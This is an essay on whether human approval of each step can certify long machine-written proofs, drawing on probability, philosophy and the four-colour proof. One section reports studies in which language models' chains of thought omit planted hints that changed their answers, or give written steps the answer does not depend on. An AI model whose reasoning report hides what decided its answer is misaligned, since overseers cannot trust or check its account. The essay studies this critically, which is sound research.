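# Can human approval of each step certify a long chain of machine reasoning?

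## What approving a step means and what it would have to certify

A proof starts from claims its readers already accept and moves, one inference at a time, to a claim they had no reason to believe before. Language models now write proofs, some too long for a specialist to have time to read. One way to decide whether to believe the result is to have a person approve each step. The value of that approval depends on exactly what the person approved, and a five-line argument is enough to show the difficulty.

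The claim, which goes back to Euclid, is that there is no largest prime number. (A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that nothing divides except 1 and itself.)

1. Take any whole number N greater than 1.
2. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to N, add 1, and call the result M.
3. Dividing M by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1, so none of those numbers divides M.
4. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor, so some prime p divides M.
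5. By line 3, p is not one of the numbers from 2 to N, so p is larger than N.

Lines 1 and 2 only introduce names. Line 3 holds because every number from 2 to N divides the product exactly, so adding 1 leaves a remainder of 1. Line 4 uses a familiar fact, and line 5 combines lines 3 and 4. A *step* is an inference of any size from earlier claims to a new one. *Step-wise approval* means that a person reads each step, judges that it follows, and accepts the argument once every step has passed.

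The five lines are an *informal proof*, which leaves some steps for human readers to supply. For example, line 4 applies only if M is greater than 1, and the reader has to check that it is. A *formal derivation* leaves no steps to the reader. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) defines it as a finite sequence of sentences in a formal language, each of them an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) print the start of the same proof in Lean, a language for derivations that a computer can check. A short proof that M is at least 2 immediately follows the definition of M, and it in turn needs the fact that the product is at least 1. In research mathematics, the formal version can be much longer. DeDeo and Duede count seventeen labelled statements in about 13,000 words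 in the informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent theorem in combinatorics, and at least 910 separate definitions and lemmas in its Lean version.

A person who approves an informal step is making a judgement close to "I could fill this in if I had to", rather than matching the step against a fixed rule. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) sets out the philosopher Yacin Hamami's precise version of this idea, in which an inference is valid if the reader can break it into immediate inferences, each an instance of a rule the reader already has. Dierk Schleicher, in the opening section of Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues' *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), describes how this works in practice. A reader may ask why any step holds, the author inserts more steps, and the questioning can go on until it reaches the axioms. It almost never goes that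 far, so approval is mostly a prediction of how the questioning would end.

### What a full set of approvals might show

Suppose a reader ticks all five lines. Someone might take the ticks to show that each step follows from what came before, that the steps fit together with none missing, that any borrowed results are true, or that the claim proved is the one somebody wanted proved. Each of these can fail while the others hold.

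Changing the end of line 4 to "so M is prime" breaks a single step. When N is 5, M is 121, which is not divisible by any number from 2 to 5 but equals 11 times 11. DeDeo and Duede use almost the same example and count the line as an error, but their version starts by supposing that N is the largest prime. A charitable reader could accept the line under that supposition, because any prime divisor of a composite M would then be N or smaller, and line 3 has excluded those. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether to approve the line, depending on which earlier claims they let it use. A bad step removes the argument's support for its conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true, as it is here. This happens in research too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven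 preprints that OpenAI had released after internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

If we restore line 4 and change line 1 to "Take any whole number N from 2 to 99", every later line still follows. But the five lines now prove only that each number below 100 has a prime above it, which leaves open whether the primes stop somewhere further on. A reader who compares each line only with the lines before it will find no error, because the missing cases are not on the page. Philosophers call a proof *surveyable* when it is short and clear enough for a person to take in and check. They distinguish *local* surveyability, being able to follow each step, from *global* surveyability, being able to grasp how the steps together prove the claim. A reader who can follow each step of a five-line proof can also grasp how the steps prove the claim, but this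 may not be true of a two-hundred-page proof with the list of cases on page 12 and the last case on page 190.

Line 4 also borrows a true result, that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. Suppose it instead read, "By a published theorem, the product of the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1, is always prime, so M is prime." The conclusion about M follows from the cited theorem, but the theorem is false, since N = 5 gives 121, which is 11 × 11. A reader who judges only whether the step follows will approve it. Bayer and colleagues describe a real case, a theorem about functions of a complex variable that Noel Baker published in 1970. About half a century later, Lasse Rempe-Gillen observed that a key step in the proof was false, and the main results of several papers that had relied on the theorem became open questions again.

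The last failure needs no change to the wording at all. Suppose that somewhere earlier the text had defined "prime" loosely, as any whole number greater than 1. Line 4 still holds, since M divides itself, and so does line 5. The argument now proves that there is no largest whole number. Something like this has happened: as DeDeo and Duede recount, an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem about primes, used a definition under which no primes existed, so that the theorem held of nothing. Ordinary vagueness can do the same damage. In January 2026 an AI system proved one version of a problem of Paul Erdős, number 728 on a public list, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that nobody was sure at first whether it was the version Erdős had meant. (A day later the work moved on to the version that forum participants had settled on, and that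 one fell too.)

When the proved statement is formal, this property is called *statement fidelity*, which means that the formal statement matches the meaning of the informal claim. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that fidelity is not easy to achieve, even though a statement is much shorter than a proof. People formalized and reviewed 50 theorem statements, and an AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. For seven other theorems, the source paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

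Reading line by line directly checks whether each step follows. To check the rest of what approval would have to certify, the reader has to consider the whole argument, look up its citations and return to the original question. Good referees do all of that, but their approval of each step is no evidence that they did.

### How sure, and on whose word

To *certify* a conclusion is to give others strong enough grounds to rely on it without redoing the work. "Strong enough" means little without a number, or at least a stated use, because we can tolerate more doubt about a conjecture that will guide next month's research than about a proof that a cryptographic system is secure. Here the grounds come from a human judge, who can be wrong. Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician, points out in *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2020) that even a short paper can contain hundreds of inferential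 steps, and that assessing each one is complex and generally fallible.

How much an approval tells us about a step depends on two rates. The *flaw rate* is the share of steps that are wrong before anyone checks them, and the *miss rate* is the share of wrong steps that a checker approves. With made-up rates of 2% and 20%, 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong and the checker approves 4 of them. If the checker also approves all 980 sound steps, about one approved step in 250 is wrong. If the flaw rate rises to 20% and the checker is just as careful, 200 steps are wrong and the checker approves 40 of them alongside 800 sound ones, so about one approved step in 21 is wrong. The same checker's approval is therefore weaker evidence that a step is correct when the text comes from a less reliable source, so a record of reliable refereeing on human papers does not automatically transfer to machine-written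 ones.

A second reader helps only to the extent that they catch what the first one missed. A flaw that all the available checkers tend to miss is a *common blind spot*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example in which the checkers were AI systems. A mathematician, Q. Tang, was using models to draft a proof of a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer had posed in 2022. After OSVerify caught a major error, a model repaired the draft, and three further reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof, so the three approvals had added very little. People who have the same training and read the same literature could share blind spots too.

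### An argument and a report of reasoning

So far we have considered texts that are meant to stand on their own. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls this property transferability. A proof has it if a relevant expert becomes convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) quotes this as a key criterion for proofs. It does not matter who wrote the proof or how they thought of it, so the five lines about primes would prove just as much if they had come to somebody in a dream.

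A language model also produces a chain of thought, which reports how it is reaching its answer. Every sentence in this report can be true, and every step can look reasonable, while it omits what decided the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for such omissions in 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart, but even the highest falls short of full disclosure.

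A model's answer also may not depend on its written steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly. They corrupted one written step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model then gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic problems, compared with 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Since the model usually got the arithmetic right despite the corrupted step, a person approving its written steps on such problems would learn little about how it reached the answer.

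If the written steps of a calculation are correct and lead to the answer, the answer is correct, however the model arrived at it. But when a model recommends one treatment over another and lists its reasons, those reasons don't establish the conclusion on their own. Approving them is useful only if the list is complete, and the reader can't tell from the list whether it is.

Some releases contain both kinds of text. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in the summer of 2026, included a manuscript, a Lean formalization and the model's narration of its thinking for each result. The manuscript is an argument, the formalization is a derivation, and the narration is an indirect report. Willison (2026) notes that the model used unpublished reasoning traces to reconstruct how the proof came together.

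### Two rival methods

One alternative is for a computer, rather than a person, to judge each step. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software that checks formal derivations written by people or models. Its designers keep the part that does the checking, the *kernel*, small so that people can audit it, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains. In the argument about primes, the kernel would check whether each step follows and whether any is missing. It would also confirm the borrowed fact if the library already contained a checked proof of it. A person would still have to judge what "prime" means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's own manual, The Lean Language Reference, likewise separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

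The other alternative is to ignore the reasoning and check only the answer. Someone who says that 121 is not prime can give 11 as a divisor, and anyone can check the division. The 11 is a *certificate*, which is data that comes with an answer and lets anyone check it quickly, however the answer was found. No single number could do the same for "there is no largest prime", because the reason to believe that claim is the argument itself. The same choice between steps and answers arises in training. *Process supervision* trains a model on judgements of its individual steps, while *outcome supervision* trains it on judgements of its final answer. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision worked better for mathematical reasoning, and Young takes this result as a reason to ask whether each step is honest as well as correct.

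### Why the question is practical

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao expects machine-written proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The public list of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number of these, according to Tao, no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and some submitters have said they are not qualified to do so.

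Tao adds that machine-written proofs can present routine and difficult steps with the same polish, which makes it harder for anyone approving steps to know where to slow down. A human author tends to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that has plainly been rewritten several times. Without such signs, a reader with a few hours to spend on a long argument has to guess where to spend them.

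## How small error rates add up over a long chain

Even a reader with unlimited time who checked every step with equal care would occasionally approve a bad one. This hardly matters in a five-line proof, but it can matter a great deal in a thousand-step argument, where the reader has a thousand chances to make that mistake.

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), grants that the rules of mathematics are certain but points out that people can make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who finishes a demonstration must therefore also judge how often their own reasoning has been right or wrong before. In this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability", and the probability is lower for more intricate questions. A mathematician grows more confident in a proof with each run through it, more confident still when friends approve it, and most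 confident when the whole learned world does. Merchants with long accounts rely on the way the books are set up as well as on the accountant's skill, and that skill gives less security as the account gets longer.

Hume argues that even adding two numbers carries a little doubt, too little to notice in a single addition. Any long sum can be broken down into such additions, so if each one were certain, the total would be too. But Hume thinks nobody is that sure of a long column of figures.

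*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* describes Hume's further argument that the remaining probability shrinks to nothing. My estimate of my own reliability is fallible, so I have to correct it by another fallible estimate, and each correction is supposed to lower my confidence. It doesn't follow that each correction must lower it. Suppose a reader of 100 steps expects to misjudge 1% of them, which gives a 37% chance of judging them all correctly. The reader then doubts the 1% and decides that the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The chance of judging every step correctly is 61% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one, so the extra doubt raises the overall chance to about 41%.

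The first part of Hume's argument is harder to avoid, and it applies to machines too. Davis (1972), in *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, concluded that a derivation or a verification has only probabilistic validity, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Davis also thought a new kind of mathematics might develop, with derivations so long that this uncertainty would be integral to the subject. John von Neumann had already faced this problem as an engineering constraint. *Von Neumann’s critique of automata theory and logic in computer science* quotes his estimate that a fast computer may perform 10¹² operations on a typical problem, so the tolerable chance of error per operation has to be small compared with 10⁻¹².

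People are nowhere near that reliable. Avigad supposes that a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step. The chance of judging every step correctly is then about 37% for 100 steps, under 14% for 200 and under 2% for 400. But somebody relying on a reader's approval needs a slightly different number, the probability that every step is sound given that the reader approved them all.

### What approval does to the odds

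Let e be the flaw rate, m the miss rate and n the number of steps. Assume for now that flaws occur independently of one another, that misses do too, and that the reader never rejects a sound step. As before, an approved step is either sound (probability 1 − e) or flawed and missed (probability e × m), so the chance that it is sound is

(1 − e) / (1 − e + e × m)

and the chance that n approved steps are all sound is this fraction raised to the power n.

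Suppose that 1% of the steps in an argument are flawed and that a human reader misses 30% of the flaws. These rates are invented, since finding real miss rates takes experiments with known errors. A step the reader approves is then sound with probability 0.99/0.993, or about 99.7%. If the reader approves all 1,000 steps of an argument, the chance that every step is sound is that probability raised to the thousandth power, or about 5%. Before the review, the chance was about 1 in 23,000, so the review raised it more than a thousandfold, but an average of three flawed steps remain.

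For a 95% chance that the whole argument is sound, a single reader could miss no more than about one flaw in 200. Several less careful readers can also reach 95% if their misses are independent. If five readers each miss 30% of flaws, the probability that all five miss a given flaw is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and the chance that the argument is sound is about 98%. With four readers, it is 92%.

Independence between readers is a lot to ask, though. Suppose that 5% of flaws are in a common blind spot, and that each reader independently misses 30% of the rest. The chance that all 1,000 steps are sound, once every reader has approved every step, is then much lower:

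| Readers | No common blind spot | 5% of flaws in a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 76% | 47% |
| 5 | 98% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, adding readers never raises the figure above about 60%, because a thousand steps contain an average of ten flaws, including an average of 0.5 flaws that no reader can see. Reducing the author's flaw rate would help more here than adding an eleventh reader. If the flaw rate fell to 0.1%, a single reader with no blind spot would reach 74%, and the ceiling with the blind spot would rise from 60% to 95%.

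Merging steps into larger ones would hardly change the chance that an approved argument is sound. If the author merges every 20 steps into one, leaving 50 large steps, each has an 18% chance of containing a flaw. If the reader still misses 30% of the flawed ones, the chance that all 50 approved steps are sound is about 4%. Finer steps help only if they make flaws easier to see.

At these rates, the reader should find about seven of the ten flaws on the first reading, and would approve all 1,000 steps only about once in 1,100 arguments. Normally the text would go back to the author. If the author repaired every flaw found and added no new ones, the repaired argument would again have about a 5% chance of being sound.

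A clean first pass may mean that the reader wasn't checking. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the reader had stopped paying attention and was approving everything. An inattentive reader always produces a clean pass and an attentive one almost never does, so a clean pass makes it about 99% likely that the reader was inattentive. The chance that the argument is sound drops from 5% to about 1 in 2,300. A clean pass may also mean that the author is more reliable than we assumed. If we had thought it equally likely that the author makes no mistakes at all, a clean pass from an attentive reader would favour that possibility by about 1,100 to 1. Which explanation is more likely depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Inserting known errors into the text would help to tell them apart.

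### Believing each step and believing them all

Both examples violate the independence assumption, in opposite directions. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a bound that doesn't need it. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. If a conclusion follows validly from some premises, its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

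We can apply the bound to a proof by treating "this step is sound" as a premise for each step. With the rates above, each approved step has an uncertainty of about 0.3%. For 100 steps the bound is about 30%, not much worse than the 26% we would get if errors were independent. For 1,000 steps the sum is over 300%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 95% chance that all 1,000 steps are sound, the average uncertainty per step could be at most one in 20,000.

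The chance of an error somewhere in a chain can be as high as the bound allows. In an example due to Henry Kyburg, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% likely, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Exactly one of the claims is always wrong, so the chance of an error is 100%, the full sum of the thousand 0.1% uncertainties. At the other extreme, all the errors in an argument might have a single cause, such as one misread definition. The steps would then be sound or unsound together, and the whole argument would be no more uncertain than one step. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

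David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox applies the same arithmetic to belief. An author has checked every claim in a book and has good reason to believe each one, but knows from experience that books like this contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

A careful reader of a long proof is in the same position. A reader who is 99.7% sure of each step, but only 5% sure that all of them are sound, can reasonably approve every step but would be wrong to believe that the whole proof is sound. Under the rule "accept the argument once every step has passed", the reader goes from believing each step to believing all of them together without any further evidence. A stricter standard for each step helps only up to some length. By Adams's bound, a reader who wants a 95% guarantee needs to be 99.95% sure of each step in a 100-step proof,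 and 99.995% sure in a 1,000-step proof. An error can also do more damage in a proof than in a book, because the last line of a proof may depend on everything before it, whereas a false date in chapter 3 of a book usually doesn't affect chapter 7.

### Proofs as networks

Mathematicians are often very confident about long proofs, and they don't seem to get that confidence by multiplying probabilities. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) try to explain it in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*. They start from the same arithmetic. At one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to have failed. But they argue that a proof is usually a network rather than a chain, because later claims refer back to many earlier ones and can support each other by several routes.

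Reaching a result by two independent lines of reasoning could make it much safer. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single line of 100 steps fails 63% of the time. If the 100 steps instead form two independent lines of 50 that lead to the same result, each line fails about 39% of the time, but both fail only about 16% of the time.

Viteri and DeDeo extracted networks of claims from 48 proofs written in Coq, including the four-colour theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They added four human texts: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics*, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They then simulated a fallible reader who keeps revisiting the claims and is more likely to believe a claim while believing its neighbours. A lemma gains support from the claims it rests on and also from the claims that rest on it, just as a sensible consequence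 makes us more comfortable with an assumption. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of time the simulated reader believes it.

At a 1% error rate per link, belief in most of the final theorems was above 99%, higher than the reliability of any single link. For Euclid's text, which has 475 claims, it was over 99.9%. A simple chain of 475 steps with the same error rate would be free of errors less than 1% of the time. As the error rate falls, belief rises suddenly. The number of routes between two claims can grow as fast as the support along each route decays, and past a certain point support spreads through the whole network.

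This can't happen in a chain, or in a tree with limited branching, because only one route connects any two claims. The effect is also weaker in a network with few connections. Belief in the final theorem reached only about 94% for Wiles's proof, and Viteri and DeDeo point out that a text written for people doesn't mention common lemmas every time it uses them. Someone who has only the text therefore sees fewer of the connections that are supposed to provide support.

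This result describes how belief forms, and false beliefs can form in the same way, which makes it hard to use in defense of approval. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a proof with a logical error may still have many reasonable-looking consequences, which could lead mathematicians to believe in it just as suddenly. Their Coq proofs had all passed a computer check, so the simulation did not test whether good proofs can be told from bad ones. They note that such a test would need a comparable collection of invalid proofs.

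The result also depends on the starting point. The simulated reader begins with a charitable bias towards each claim, set at 75% in the main illustrations. If it starts neutral instead, it comes to believe some parts of the network and disbelieve others. The final 99.9% is therefore partly the initial bias amplified, and it should not be read as the probability that the theorem is true.

The simulation also wrongly treats every link as extra support. When a step cites two lemmas, it usually needs both, so the second lemma is one more thing that can go wrong. Extra reasoning protects against error when it provides another way to reach the conclusion, as in the example with two lines of 50 steps. Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, treat mathematics as the output of an error-prone reasoner and offer a Bayesian justification for believing a claim more strongly when several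 lines of reasoning support it. Their justification seems right, but a densely connected proof may contain only one complete line of reasoning.

### Where the reliability of practice comes from

Avigad offers a different explanation, which addresses correctness as well as confidence. It starts from the now standard view that an informal proof is correct if a corresponding formal derivation exists. One wrong inference in a thousand spoils a formal derivation, but an informal proof can survive a misstated lemma if the fix is easy. The exponential arithmetic therefore overstates the risk to the theorem.

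How much this calculation overstates the danger depends on the share of flaws that nobody can repair. If that share were one in twenty, the example with 1,000 steps and one reader would have an 86% chance of containing no fatal flaw, compared with a 5% chance of containing no flaw at all. Published proofs that later failed give some idea of how often fatal flaws occur. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematical Practice* (Hamami, 2020) makes the related point that mathematicians expect repairable proofs to be corrected and the others rejected over repeated rounds of checking, without demanding that every new proof be correct. This is more reassuring about old, much-used theorems than about recent proofs.

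Avigad also describes habits that make errors less likely to survive, such as reducing what the reader has to keep in mind. Mathematicians break proofs into lemmas, each with a clear statement that others can use without rereading its proof. Readers can check a lemma separately, and the author can often repair it without changing the rest. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 steps are in lemmas that people have used safely for decades. If we take those as given, only 250 steps are new, and the chance that they are all sound after one reader approves them is 47%, compared with 5% for all 1,000.

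Another habit is to write so that mistakes are easy to see. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jonathan Borwein showed a computer calculation that gave a negative answer for a complicated sum with no negative terms. Borwein considered this a strength of the software, because an obviously wrong answer prompts people to look for the error. Stating lemmas as generally as possible has a similar effect. "Hence B" in the middle of a proof may depend on anything that came earlier, but readers can look for a counterexample to a general lemma that specifies exactly when B holds. For example, a proof about groups might use the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ from ordinary arithmetic. If the rule is stated for all groups, a trained reader will know that order can matter when combining elements, and can refute it with a group of six elements.

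Redundancy also makes a result more reliable. If there are three independent ways to reach it and each has a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. Mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, and they often mention a second way to prove a lemma even within a single paper.

The philosopher Brendan Larvor replied to Avigad in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*. Larvor admires the list of habits but denies that it supports the standard view, because the habits help people reason about things they understand and have nothing to do with formal derivations. Even in school algebra, people can easily divide by zero without noticing unless they think about what the symbols mean.

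In one of Larvor's examples, the task is to show that the skins of two potatoes both contain a closed loop of the same size and shape. The solution is to imagine pushing one potato into the other and look at where the surfaces meet. Someone could translate this into a formal derivation, but a person who finds the solution convincing is thinking about potatoes. Larvor adds that most of Avigad's advice would serve a lawyer or a historian equally well, so it can't fully explain why mathematics is more reliable than law or history.

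Avigad could accept most of this and still hold that a correct proof is one with a corresponding derivation. He and Larvor disagree about what correctness is, but we don't need to settle that here. Larvor seems right that many of the habits rely on the reader's understanding of the subject, so their value depends on how much of the argument the reader can see.

### What is left when the reader sees one step at a time

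If a system shows a person a single step, along with the earlier claims it cites, and asks whether the step follows, division into lemmas keeps more of its value than the other supports above. A clear lemma gives the reader everything needed to judge a step that uses it. Someone still has to confirm that the lemma's hypotheses are the same in its proof and in its application, which may be hundreds of steps apart.

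A reader can still check a general claim on its own if the author has stated it in full. For instance, a reader can test "for all a and b in any group, (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ" against an example without knowing why the proof needs it. "Hence B" is much harder to test alone, because the reader doesn't know which earlier assumptions are in force. A reader may miss Borwein's kind of error entirely. In a forty-line calculation, the reader who sees the negative answer may never see that all the terms were positive or zero.

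A reader who checks single steps can't use the fact that a lemma has a second, independent proof, because that is a fact about the whole argument. Under the rule that every step must pass, the second proof even counts against the argument, since it adds more steps that could fail. Similarly, the reader may see that a step is wrong but not know whether the theorem depends on it.

Independent readers are still an option, because their value doesn't depend on how much of the argument each one sees. Showing them single steps might even make their misses more independent. People who know that a famous conjecture is at stake, or who found the previous ten pages convincing, may all relax at the same bad step. Viteri and DeDeo's simulation illustrates how that kind of confidence could spread. A reader who doesn't know where the argument is going has less reason to be charitable, but also can't notice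 that the conclusion is absurd. Readers who see only single steps will also all miss any flaw that is visible only across several steps.

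## Philosophical arguments over proofs too long to survey

Descartes thought that a long deduction could remain doubtful even after a reader had seen that every step was right. The *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, a treatise he left unfinished around 1628, gives the example of someone who works out how A is related to B, then B to C, C to D and D to E. This person still doesn't see how A is related to E, and can infer it only by remembering all four results. In Rule VII, Descartes advises going through the chain repeatedly, in one continuous movement of thought, until the reasoner hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole chain at once. He wanted this to protect against error, since overlooking even the smallest link would destroy the certainty of the conclusion. In Rule XI he adds that the exercise enlarges the mind's capacity.

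Nobody can rehearse a thousand steps in this way. In notes on the foundations of mathematics from the late 1930s, Wittgenstein instead required that a proof be surveyable, which he explained in terms of copying. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his remark: "Only a structure whose reproduction is an easy task is called a 'proof'." We must be able to tell for certain whether a copy is the same proof as the original. A row of 1,000 pencil strokes would fail this test, because nobody can see whether a copy has 1,000 strokes or 999 without counting them.

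The philosopher Felix Mühlhölzer takes this to be a purely formal requirement that does not depend on how much a person can take in at a glance. Enayat (2026) reads it similarly in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, saying that people must be able to recognize and reproduce the proof, but that it need not be short or easy. A long proof can meet that standard, but so can a wrong one, because careful copying preserves errors. Surveyability in this sense is therefore weak evidence that the steps are sound.

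### How the four-colour proof works

These ideas became urgent in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are always enough to give neighbouring countries on a flat map different colours. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains the proof, whose strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe's failed attempt in 1879.

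Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Arthur Cayley had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. The next step is to look for small clusters of countries, called configurations. A configuration is *reducible* if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a reducible configuration, because we could remove the configuration, colour the remaining smaller map with four colours, and extend the colouring. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest five-colour map would have to contain a reducible configuration, which is impossible, so no map needs five colours.

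A country with only three neighbours is reducible, since the neighbours use at most three colours. Larger configurations, such as the Birkhoff diamond, take more work. The diamond is a cluster of four five-sided countries with a ring of six countries around it. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after some colour swaps. With a ring of 14 countries, the largest size that Appel and Haken needed, there are 199,291 colourings to consider.

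To show that a set is unavoidable, they used a method called discharging. They gave each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k, so a five-sided country got 1 and a seven-sided one got −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on any map add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules. If every country on a map containing none of the configurations in the set must end up with a charge of zero or less, the total can't be 12, so no such map exists.

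Appel and Haken did the discharging by hand, using 487 rules and investigating about 10,000 neighbourhoods. Computers took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Appel and Haken estimated that a person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for one of the harder configurations. Accounts differ on the size of the final set, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reconciles the figures. Appel and Haken announced 1,936 configurations when they submitted the proof, removed about 100 before publication, and noted that another 352 were unnecessary, which left 1,482.

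The handwritten part, at 700 pages, was also hard to check. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped with months of work in which one person wrote a section and two others read it for mistakes. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

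### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof meant changing what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, convince people, and they are surveyable and formalizable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, since no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime.
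3. Computers fill the gap, and our confidence in computers rests on empirical facts about how they work, so relying on them brings experiments into mathematics.
4. We therefore know the four-colour theorem only *a posteriori*, through experience, and it is the first mathematical theorem of which this is true.

Tymoczko concluded that some mathematics has empirical content, and that mathematical theorems are not always more certain than results in natural science. In 1970, the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had already described a computer-assisted result of his own "in the way one would describe an experiment", as quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. He thought the way to check it was for somebody else to attack the problem independently, with a different program on a different machine.

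A weakness of the argument is that "surveyable" changes meaning. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes means that a person can take in the proof at a glance, and sometimes that a person can verify it step by step or do the calculations by hand. Many accepted proofs can't be taken in at a glance, so the first premise is false in that sense. If "surveyable" instead means checkable by hand in a lifetime, the second premise depends on how long people live, which seems a poor basis for a new category of knowledge. Appel denied the second premise even on that reading, arguing in 1984 that the proof could be put in a form that one mathematician could check in a lifetime of work. He also argued that its computer part was already "easily replicable", because it repeatedly used a few simple algorithms that a skeptical reader could program.

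Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complex for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that a computer produces by the usual methods. Worries about errors concern whether the proof is correct. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but someone deciding whether to rely on the theorem still needs a reason to think that what the computer produced is a correct proof, and his distinction does not provide one.

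In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted the empirical element but denied that it was new. Suppose I work out on paper that 17 × 24 is 408. To accept the result, I have to believe that I made no slip and that the figure at the bottom of the page is 408. Both beliefs are about particular marks and events, so ordinary calculation was already partly empirical. Kai-Yee Wong notes that Detlefsen and Luker took this to follow from Tymoczko's own view, which would make typical proofs empirical.

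Followers of Wittgenstein resist that consequence. Shelley Stillwell, whose work Secco and Pereira discuss, points out that an experiment can be repeated faithfully with a different result. But if two attempts at 17 × 24 give 408 and 398, we conclude that one contained a mistake, and we don't count it as the same calculation. Stuart Shanker went further and concluded from the distinction between proofs and experiments that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution to the four-colour problem and had not proved a theorem. Secco and Pereira think this goes too far, because a description of the algorithms can serve as a rule for carrying them out, and people can survey the rule even if they can't survey every calculation made under it.

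Tyler Burge argues that knowledge gained by relying on a computer or another person need not be empirical. I need working eyes to read Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, but my eyesight is no part of the proof. Experience enables me to grasp the proof, and Burge thinks it can have the same role when I learn a theorem from someone else. His view depends on a distinction between justification and entitlement, which is explained in a review of his *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People have a *justification* for a belief when they can cite good reasons for it, but they can have an *entitlement* to a belief without being able to cite any. Burge holds that we are entitled to accept what another rational source presents as true unless we have some reason for doubt.

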